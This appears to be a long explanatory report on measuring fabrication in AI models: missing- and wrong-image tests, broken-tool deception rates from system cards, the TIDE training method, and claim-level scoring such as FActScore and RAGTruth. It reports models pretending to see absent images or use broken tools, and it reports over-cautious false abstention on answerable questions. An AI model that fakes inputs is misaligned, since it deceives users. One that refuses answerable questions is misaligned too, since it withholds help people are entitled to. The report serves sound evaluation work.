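B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for removing these questions from an existing benchmark. It has three main steps:

1. Run all the models under comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Delete every question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Run the models again on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro as the models, B-Clean removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro. Random guessing alone would remove a large share of the questions, so these figures don't measure the share that can be answered without a picture. A random guess at a five-option question is wrong four times in five, so three independent guesses would all be wrong with probability (4/5)³, or 51%. Three models guessing at random would therefore remove about 49% of MicroVQA,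 and ten would remove 89%. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question in this version, three would remove 58%.

All three models beat chance on MicroVQA without images, so some of its questions must contain clues to their answers. Oddly, the models' correct answers overlapped little. If each model's correct answers had been independent of the others', together they would have covered 79% of the questions, almost exactly the share B-Clean removed. If the models had relied on the same clues, they would have got the same questions right, and fewer would have been removed. Correct answers overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where the same calculation gives 82% and 85%. For MicroVQA, either the three models had learned quite different things or they answered many of the deleted questions correctly by luck.

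B-Clean also makes a benchmark harder for reasons unrelated to vision. It deletes questions that a model can answer without the picture by ruling out four absurd options, which the model would usually get right with the picture too. It keeps questions on which background knowledge leads the model to a wrong option. Random guessing would score 20% on MicroVQA, but a model that ignored pictures and always gave the same answer to the same question would score 0% on the cleaned set, because the set contains only questions it got wrong without the pictures.

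This may be why GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. It got 37 of the 240 remaining questions right, while random guessing would average 48, though the shortfall could be partly bad luck. The two Gemini models scored 22.1% and 23.2%, barely above chance. The cleaning removed most of the questions on which the models could have shown that they can use microscope images, so these low scores don't mean that they can hardly do so.

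Asadi and colleagues say that cleaned scores are not absolute measures and are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. They report that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that the original rankings partly reflected skill at answering without images. But Gemini-3-Pro was first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning. Only second and third place changed, and the new gaps are about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Asking each question several times with the options shuffled would be a better filter, because a model would rarely guess correctly every time.

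### Company tests with missing images and broken tools

AI companies run missing-input tests on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two. One uses CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. The other asks questions that require web browsing when the browsing tool doesn't work. The figures are the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive:

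| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Charts removed | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing images and disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The results are good evidence that this training worked on the failures it targeted, but weaker evidence about how the model handles other kinds of missing information.

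The improvement on missing images did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, gives these rates for the reasoning versions:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Charts removed, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Charts removed, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |

OpenAI found that some of the prompts had rules, such as "Only output an integer", that prevented the model from mentioning a missing chart. GPT-5.2 tended to follow the rule and make up a number. Strict rules cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the rules were lenient. Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest in general while getting worse at detecting a missing image.

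These results help to explain how GPT-5 could have a rate of only 9% when Asadi and colleagues reported high mirage rates for a group of models that included it. The two tests differ in at least three ways:

- **Prompts.** OpenAI removed charts, and had trained GPT-5 to admit when an image was missing. Phantom-0 covers 20 categories, most of them far from charts.
- **Settings.** OpenAI's 9% is for GPT-5 with reasoning. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT models with reasoning and with it switched off, through an API and without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer).
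- **Judging.** OpenAI counted responses that it classified as deceptive. Asadi and colleagues counted every response that neither mentioned the missing image nor sounded unsure, which is a wider net.

As far as these two sources show, nobody has published a run of GPT-5 that changes these one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap each one explains. The prompt could easily account for much of it. GPT-5.2's rate was 35 points higher under strict output rules than under lenient ones, and Asadi and colleagues pushed most models above 90% by adding one instruction. OpenAI's figures may not be comparable between cards either. The GPT-5.2 card describes the chart test as measuring whether the model "attempts an answer", so different scoring could explain some of the rise from GPT-5's 9% to GPT-5.1's 34%.

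OpenAI's later cards put more weight on other tests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model deceives users on prompts that represent ordinary use. This is more relevant to most users, but the test will include few prompts with missing pictures if they are rare in ordinary use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again tests broken tools. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but without a working search tool, and the test counts how often its final message fails to admit this. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often either model failed, since it would be the same for rates of 50% and 5% as for 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions that its own products use to discourage deception, so users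 of those products may see fewer failures.

Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" when a model acts as if it had an attachment the user never sent or a tool that is not available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview treats input hallucinations separately from factual ones, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card. On two input tests, Mythos Preview responded honestly 84.8% and 93.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 89.5% and 91.8% of the time. The implied failure rates of roughly 6% to 15% are close to OpenAI's figures for broken tools, but the tests used different prompts and scoring, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

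### Blank images and wrong images

A missing picture is relatively easy to notice. It is harder to notice that a hospital's software has attached another patient's scan. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, test for both problems by showing a model the same question with four different images:

- the real image that the question is about
- a blank image, which is completely black
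- a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's chest X-ray
- a wrong image from another domain, such as an invoice in place of an X-ray

Only the real image supports an answer. The test has 1,000 questions from ten domains, including pathology slides, documents and video frames, so each model gives 3,000 responses without valid evidence. The mirage rate is the share of those responses in which the model answers as if it had the right image.

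Responses to wrong images are harder to score than responses to missing ones. A model given the wrong X-ray may describe that X-ray accurately, so the input supports its description even though it doesn't answer the intended question. Ahmed and colleagues give their judge, GPT-5.5, a caption of the image the model saw. The judge counts a response as a mirage unless it points out the problem or describes what the wrong image shows. They also tried the judging prompt from Asadi and colleagues, which has the judge consider only the response. With that prompt, measured mirage rates for untrained models were 70.0% to 97.9%, compared with 45.0% to 88.2% when the judge had captions.

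Both judges overcount mirages. Two people labelled 420 responses without knowing which model had produced them, and a third settled disagreements. Measured against these labels, the judge with captions flagged 96% of the mirages, but only 60% of the responses it flagged were mirages, compared with 48% for the judge without captions. Some of the mistakes made by the judge without captions involved wrong images, which Phantom-0 does not use, but the result is still a reason to suspect that Phantom-0's rates are somewhat high. The two annotators also found wrong images difficult, disagreeing on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images from the same domain, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

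### Why models answer anyway

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to look at the picture when the question makes the answer predictable. Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

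H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A when only the question Q is known. H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty when the image V is also known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the image provides 1 bit of information. If "no" is right 90% of the time, it provides 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08 bits. A model therefore gains less from learning to use the image when the answers are more predictable.

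The training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so training does not determine what a model should do with them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model answers about the image most likely to accompany the question. Since people tend to collect medical images that show something notable, this would explain why Gemini-3-Pro's invented diagnoses leaned towards disease. This explanation rests on an assumption about how models behave, unlike the formula.

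Their remedy is a training method called TIDE. Its first stage adjusts the link between the model's image and language components so that questions match the right images better than wrong ones. Its second stage shows the model each question with all four kinds of image and teaches it to decline to answer for three of them. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

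The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that they trained four times, show where the remaining mirages are:

| Image shown | Measure | Before training | After training (average of four runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other domain | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Real | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The trained model almost never invented an answer about a blank image, but it still did so for about a quarter of the same-domain images. To decline questions about those, it has to detect that the X-ray lacks what the question is about, even though the image otherwise looks right.

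Testers need wrong images as well as blank ones. Ahmed and colleagues trained a version of Qwen on real and blank images only. It produced no mirages on blank images, so it would have scored perfectly on a blank-image test, but it produced them on 91.6% of wrong images from either domain. Training on unanswerable text questions, with the real image still present, taught the model to refuse certain questions but not to check the image, and left the overall mirage rate at 77.3%.

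Strict output rules affect the mirage rate in these tests too. Telling the untrained Qwen model to answer directly doubled the rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%. After TIDE, the same instruction raised it only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

The same process produced the training images and all the test images above, so a model might have learned patterns specific to that process. The best check is MMStar, an outside benchmark for which Ahmed and colleagues made the blank and wrong images by a different method. On MMStar, TIDE cut the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on the real images hardly changed.

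### False abstention

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a missing-input test, as silent speech recognisers and empty captions do on theirs. Missing-input tests therefore also need the false abstention rate, the share of questions with valid evidence that the model fails to answer. This rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random starting point. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions.

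The lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9%, came at an even higher price. It belongs to one of two training runs of another open model, InternVL3-8B:

| InternVL3-8B | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 13.5% | 6.2% | 49.6% |
| Second run | 2.9% | 44.3% | 35.9% |

Anyone who saw only the mirage rates would choose the second run, which failed to answer almost half of the questions it had the evidence for.

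Much of the variation between runs seems to come from how cautious each model is. Ahmed and colleagues made one Qwen model less likely to begin its response with a refusal, without retraining it. Its false abstention rate fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while its mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. When they adjusted two runs to have the same false abstention rate, the runs' mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 8.1 points before. A fair comparison of two models should hold one of the rates fixed.

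The same trade-off applies to prompts. When instructed to abstain if the image didn't support an answer, the untrained Qwen model had a mirage rate of 7.0% and a false abstention rate of 38.0%. Making the model decide whether the image supported the question before answering lowered the mirage rate to 0.8% but raised false abstention to 71.4%. TIDE loses fewer good answers than these prompts do. It has less of an advantage over separate programs that check whether the image fits the question and block the model if it doesn't. The best of these programs matched TIDE's mirage rate on Qwen with a slightly lower false abstention rate, but the model used with it answered fewer of the real questions correctly (38.4%, against 45.4% with TIDE).

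Whether an abstention is false also depends on the quality of the evidence. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the real images, a version of Qwen with only the second stage of training went from abstaining 22.2% of the time to 74.8%. Declining to read a badly blurred scan is often the right decision, so a test for false abstentions should include only images that a person could answer from.

### Pictures that are present but unused

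A model that invents a description when the picture is missing might also ignore a picture it does have. Removing the input cannot directly show whether this happens. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in the internal activity of two open models that were answering questions with the images present.

They first had to decide which answers to treat as mirages. They ran each question with and without its image. If both runs reached the same answer in similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like". If the model said that it could not answer without the image, they labelled the answer given with the image as genuine. They acknowledge that these labels are only a proxy. A model may guess correctly without the image and then reach the same answer by looking at it.

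They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's internal values. On pairs of reworded questions about the same image, a basic probe was right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between the two responses in a pair were right 71% to 97% of the time, but they can't be used when there is only one response. When Ben-Levi and colleagues based the labels on B-Clean's rule instead, probe accuracy fell substantially. That fits the suspicion that the model answered many of the questions B-Clean removes correctly by luck, though other explanations are possible.

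The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions offer few clues, and less well where the wording offers more. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model answers from the wording alone, and sometimes it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from benchmark questions would address only the first cause. They have not yet tested the idea by altering the model's internal values and checking whether its answers change.

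## Checking written claims against a source

Removing a document shows whether a model notices that it is missing. But a model can also add unsupported claims to a summary when the document is there, and these sit among claims that are perfectly accurate. To count them, researchers check the text claim by claim, usually in four steps:

1. Split the output into claims that each give one piece of information.
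2. Find the parts of the source that bear on each claim.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Combine the labels into a score for the response or the model.

Researchers check claims against a source in summaries, answers based on documents, and long factual texts such as biographies. For a biography, the source is usually an encyclopedia or the web, and the model may not have had that material in its input.

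Suppose a model has to summarise this invented news report:

> The Harbour Street library, which opened in 1962, closed in March after a burst pipe flooded its basement. Repairs cost £40,000. The library reopened on 12 June.

The model writes: "The Harbour Street library opened in 1962. It closed in March after a burst pipe flooded the basement. It reopened in July, and the council's insurer paid for the repairs." That makes five claims:

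| Claim | Evidence in the news report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1962 | Gives the same year | Supported |
| It closed in March | Gives the same month | Supported |
| A burst pipe flooded the basement | Gives the same cause | Supported |
| It reopened in July | Gives 12 June | Contradicted |
| The council's insurer paid for the repairs | Gives the cost, but not who paid | Not addressed |

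The source supports three of the five claims, so the summary's supported-or-not score is 60%. The score would be the same if the model had replaced the July claim with one about ruined maps, leaving two claims unaddressed, or had replaced the insurer claim with a repair bill of £400,000, leaving two contradicted. Reporting the shares of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims (here 60%, 20% and 20%) distinguishes the three summaries.

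The share of claims that the source doesn't address is closer to a fabrication rate than the share that it contradicts. The model could have written "July" because it misread "June" in the news report, but the report contains nothing that the model could have misread as the insurer it mentioned.

### FActScore and the single claim

The claim-level score that much later work builds on comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They scored "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, because whole sentences were too coarse. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For one response,

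f = supported facts / all facts

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts that it answers. A ten-fact biography therefore counts as much as a sixty-fact one, and a refusal doesn't count at all.

The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

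Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the facts in each biography, and a second group checked every fact against English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. This table converts their results to shares of the facts in the biographies that each system actually wrote:

| Label | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
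|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (the FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

The systems in the table are old, but the results still show that 100% minus the FActScore is not the rate of unsupported facts, because irrelevant facts also lower the score. They accounted for more than half of the gap between PerplexityAI's score and 100%. PerplexityAI answers using a search engine, and it often copied results that had little to do with the person. Other facts were irrelevant because they depended on an earlier unsupported fact, so an invented fact can lower the score both directly and by making later facts irrelevant.

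The "not supported" label also covers several kinds of claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. Thirteen contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. For example, one biography called a baseball player Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Another seven were missing from pages where one would expect to find them, such as a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). The researchers called these "page-level contradictions", reasoning that the fact would have appeared in Wikipedia if it were true. Under the three labels used here, they are unaddressed. Five more were matters of opinion, often copied from Wikipedia itself, and in three cases the annotators had made a mistake. Thirty facts is a small sample, but it would be unwise to read any "not supported" rate as a fabrication rate.

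ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. All three systems also stated unsupported facts more often towards the end of a biography, much as captioning models do in long descriptions.

### Conflicting and baseless content

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, keep contradicted and unaddressed content apart. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant text and gives it to the model to work from. Six models each did 2,965 tasks, which involved answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from a data record and reviews, or summarising the news. Annotators then marked the offending words in the 17,790 responses and gave each stretch one of four labels:

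- *Evident conflict* is a plain clash with the source, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name.
- *Subtle conflict* is a change of wording that alters the meaning.
- *Evident baseless information* is an invented detail with nothing behind it.
- *Subtle baseless information* is an inferred detail, insight or sentiment that goes beyond the source.

The annotators marked baseless content or conflicts with the source in 43% of the responses. The rate was between 28% and 31% for questions and news, but 69% for the business descriptions. Baseless content was much more common than conflicts, especially in answers to questions, so a checker that looks only for contradictions would have missed most of what the annotators found.

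One of the conflicts is an example of ordinary error. The retrieved passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The model told the user to book between weeks 20 and 32 for the best pictures. It took every number from the passage but merged two separate statements.

The "baseless" label closely but not exactly matches fabrication. Annotators applied it to unsupported details even when they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, which agrees with the definition of fabrication used here. They gave these details an extra tag so that other researchers could exclude them. They also applied the label when a model treated an empty field in the data record as a "no", for example by writing that a restaurant had no outdoor seating. This looks more like a misreading of the blank than a fabrication,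 but these cases have their own tag too, so anyone counting fabrications can exclude them.

Researchers still use RAGTruth to test automatic detectors, but they don't always use its categories. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores detectors on whole answers. A detector can do well on that test without being able to tell a wrong number from an invented one.

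### Supported, and also an answer

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark designed to prevent this. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law.

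Judge models check whether the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail. A response also fails if the judges find that it doesn't adequately address the request. Suppose a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports that reply, but the reply fails because it doesn't say what the challenges were.

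The adequacy check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the ranks of the top two models. It was probably a weak filter, because a response failed only if all three judges called it inadequate. If the published error rates mean what they appear to, each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate answers in a trial, and requiring all three to agree can only increase the number missed.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored 15 models on the same prompts with new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Some of the results were:

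| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

Newer models did not reliably score higher on the document tests. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro came first in the overall FACTS ranking, which averages document tests with tests of memory, web search and image questions, but it scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on documents. The document score is therefore more useful than the overall ranking for choosing a model to summarise documents.

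The top score has fallen from 83.6% on the first version of the benchmark, but the new judges are stricter, so the drop doesn't show that models got worse. In a trial on 320 responses, human raters failed 68, Gemini 1.5 Pro (one of the original judges) failed 13, and GPT-5 with the new judging prompt failed 115.

Responses can also have a pass rate of 74% when far fewer than 26% of their claims lack support. If each response had 20 claims and errors were independent, an unsupported rate of 1.5% per claim would be enough to fail 26% of the responses.

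FACTS Grounding groups claims that the source contradicts with claims it doesn't address, so the library summary would fail whether its only fault was the wrong month or the invented insurer. This seems a waste, because two of the three original judges had to label each sentence "supported", "unsupported" or "contradictory" before the verdicts were combined, and those labels could have given a separate rate for each kind of error.

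The image part of the suite reports coverage and contradictions separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. GPT-5 covered the essential facts in fewer answers (59.9%) but avoided contradictions in more (64.7%). However, an invented detail can pass the contradiction check if nothing in the picture, the annotators' list of facts or common knowledge conflicts with it.

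### Counting claims and counting responses

The choice of unit can change how large an improvement looks, and sometimes which model is ahead. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims and looked for major and minor errors. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the last is calculated from them:

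| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5 (fast version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

Compared with o3, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had 65% fewer errors per claim and 78% fewer responses with a major error. The fast version's reductions compared with GPT-4o were 26% and 44%. The per-claim and per-response figures are both accurate, but the per-response reductions sound much better. The order of o3 and GPT-4o also changes between the first two columns, though the gaps are small enough that this may be chance.

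Of the two columns, only the claim rate includes minor errors. That is why the reasoning version could have an error in one in 22 claims, with seven or eight claims per response, yet have a major error in fewer than one in 20 responses.

The number of incorrect claims in a response also depends on its length. The fast version of GPT-5 made about 6.5 claims per response, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o. It made 38% fewer incorrect claims per response, partly because it was more accurate and partly because it made fewer claims. The reasoning version made far fewer errors than o3 and nearly as many correct claims, so users lost little information.

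RAGTruth has a smaller example in its business descriptions. Annotators marked at least one passage in 290 of GPT-4's responses and 272 of GPT-3.5's, so GPT-4 looks slightly worse by that count. GPT-4 had fewer marked passages in total, 354 against 384, but it also wrote less, so it had more of them per hundred words, 0.27 against 0.18.

OpenAI's figures measure whether claims are true, not whether the source text supports them. If a ChatGPT user pasted in the library story and got back the claim about the insurer, the grader would mark it correct as long as a local newspaper's website confirmed it. The claims it marks incorrect could be misreadings, outdated facts or inventions, so the figures give ChatGPT's overall error rate without showing how much of it is fabrication.

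OpenAI also ran tests on prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers. One instance of o3 listed the claims relevant to the prompt, and others checked them on the web in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. Unlike FActScore's own scoring method, this one does not count irrelevant claims against the model and uses the web instead of Wikipedia, so the results are not comparable with those of Min and colleagues. On these prompts, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. On the ChatGPT conversations, its error rate per claim was only about 2.8 times lower.

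### Splitting and retrieval errors

A claim-level score depends on how the checker divides the text into claims. Suppose the library summary had ended with "the council's insurer, Marlow Mutual, paid for the repairs". A checker could count that as one claim or as three: the council has an insurer, the insurer is Marlow Mutual, and it paid. Counting it as three lowers the summary's score from 60% to 43% (three supported claims out of seven). Splitting the accurate sentences into more claims would raise the score again.

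Checkers seem to differ a great deal in how finely they split text into claims. Min and colleagues found about 35 facts in an average ChatGPT biography of 155 words, or one for every four or five words. OpenAI's grader found fewer than nine claims in an average response. Differences between the texts may explain some of the gap, but comparing claim-level rates from checkers that split text differently would be risky.

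Splitting can also change what a claim means. "The council denied that the flood had destroyed the town archive" might become "The flood had destroyed the town archive", the opposite of what the council said. A checker can't verify a claim that begins "It reopened" without knowing what "it" refers to. And if a biography makes up a claim that its subject won an award and then describes the award's history correctly, the history is true as a separate claim, even though it is part of the fabrication in the biography.

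Even a well-formed claim gets the wrong label if the checker misses the evidence, so a narrow search can make a supported claim look fabricated. Annotators in the FActScore study made this mistake with PerplexityAI's claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul*, which Wikipedia confirms on its page about *Românul* but not on its page about Arbore.

With no search at all, the error can go the other way. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge facts from its own memory, and then with retrieved Wikipedia passages:

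| Biographies written by | Score from human checking | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged facts from memory, it accepted so many false ones that it ranked the three systems in the wrong order, with its own biographies first. With retrieval, it ranked them correctly. The problem is less serious when the source is one short document, since the judge can read all of it.

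### Inference and padding

Reasonable inferences are a hard case for claim checkers too. A strict judge might reject the claim that the library was closed for about three months, because the story doesn't give that figure. One of the FACTS Grounding judge prompts allows outside knowledge only where it is "truly trivial". The benchmark also excludes requests that need calculation or complex reasoning, which avoids many of these disputes but makes its results less informative about work such as analysing accounts.

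RAGTruth's label for subtle baseless information keeps inferred details apart from plain inventions, though it puts them together with unsupported opinions.

The opposite problem is padding, which can raise a score because every claim has equal weight. If the library summary added five trivial claims that the story supports, such as "the library has a basement", its score would rise from 60% to 80% with both errors still in it. Padding doesn't help under a rule like that of FACTS Grounding, where each extra claim is another chance to fail. That rule favors short answers instead, so it needs the adequacy check.

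FActScore can also give the same score to very different amounts of error. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca wrote about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46. On average, an Alpaca biography therefore contained roughly ten unsupported facts and a Vicuna biography roughly 27. Vicuna's biographies also contained more than twice as many supported facts as Alpaca's. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate with the score.

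Evaluators can also measure coverage. Bang and colleagues scored long answers based on Wikipedia for both precision (the share of claims that are supported) and recall. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama 3.1 405B, 65% against 57%, but lower recall, 59% against 74%. Llama had the higher combined score, 62% against 59%.

Their recall measure, "recall@32", as usually defined, gives full marks for any 32 supported claims, so padding would improve it too. Trivia is less likely to raise a score based on a list of essential facts. Such a list would help with an example from Min and colleagues, a biography of Mary I of England that is factually precise but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

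### Citations to works that don't exist

It is hard to prove that nothing supports a claim when the permitted evidence is the whole web. An invented citation is much easier to detect, because a citation names one particular work. The checker looks for the work in library catalogues and publication databases, and then reads it to see whether it backs up the sentence. There are four likely results:

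| What the checker finds | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The work exists and supports the sentence | Supported |
| The work exists, but the citation has a wrong year or a misspelled author | Ordinary error in the citation |
| The work exists but does not support the sentence | Unsupported claim with a real citation |
| No such work exists | Fabricated citation |

Catalogues miss some reports, theses and older books, so a failed search should lead to a second one before anyone calls the work invented. Some citations also mix real and invented details, such as a real researcher's name on a paper that the researcher never wrote. If no paper matches, the citation is still a fabrication.

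Both checks are necessary because a citation does not guarantee support. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones. People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia passage that credited the film *Kick* with several awards for a first-time director and cited a news article that did not support this.

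Researchers can also test existence from the other direction, by making up a name and asking a model about it. Bang and colleagues did this in 2025 with 13 language models. They asked for information about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a printer from a brand called JetPrintIMIO. No accurate description is possible, so a model that gives one has invented it. The false acceptance rate is the share of these questions on which the model fails to hold back. Averaged over three runs, some of the rates were:

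| Model | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% |

These models are from 2024, and current ones may do much better. Their results vary widely, and size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the small Llama model did far better than GPT-4o. As with yes-or-no questions about absent objects, the user introduces the false name and the model only has to treat it as real. A citation check can count works that the model made up without that prompting, which is closer to what a reader of its reports would encounter.

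## Separating wrong answers from admissions of ignorance

When a model answers factual questions from memory, with no document, image or search result to check against, testers can compare its answers with a key and count wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance. SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, does this with 4,326 short questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

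OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the SimpleQA results of two of the company's smaller models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Out of 100 such questions, o4-mini would answer two more correctly than the other model, which makes it slightly more accurate, but it would also answer 49 more incorrectly.

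### Accuracy, hallucination rate and index

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a harder test of the same kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. A grading model sorts the responses into four groups: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a). The test has three scores:

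accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A partially correct answer is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8. The index counts it neither for nor against the model.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini's hallucination rate is 75/76, or about 99%, and its index is 24 − 75 = −51. The rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini is 26/78, or 33%, and its index is −4. gpt-5-thinking-mini does better on both scores, although o4-mini has higher accuracy. The 99% is a share of the questions that o4-mini didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. It means that o4-mini almost always gave a wrong answer to those questions instead of abstaining.

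In the first round of AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so they gave wrong answers to about 39% and 49% of all questions, respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index score, 4.8, with slightly lower accuracy (36%). Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by abstaining from every question.

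A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed 600 questions that it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected some, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model and renamed the index the "Net Score". Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

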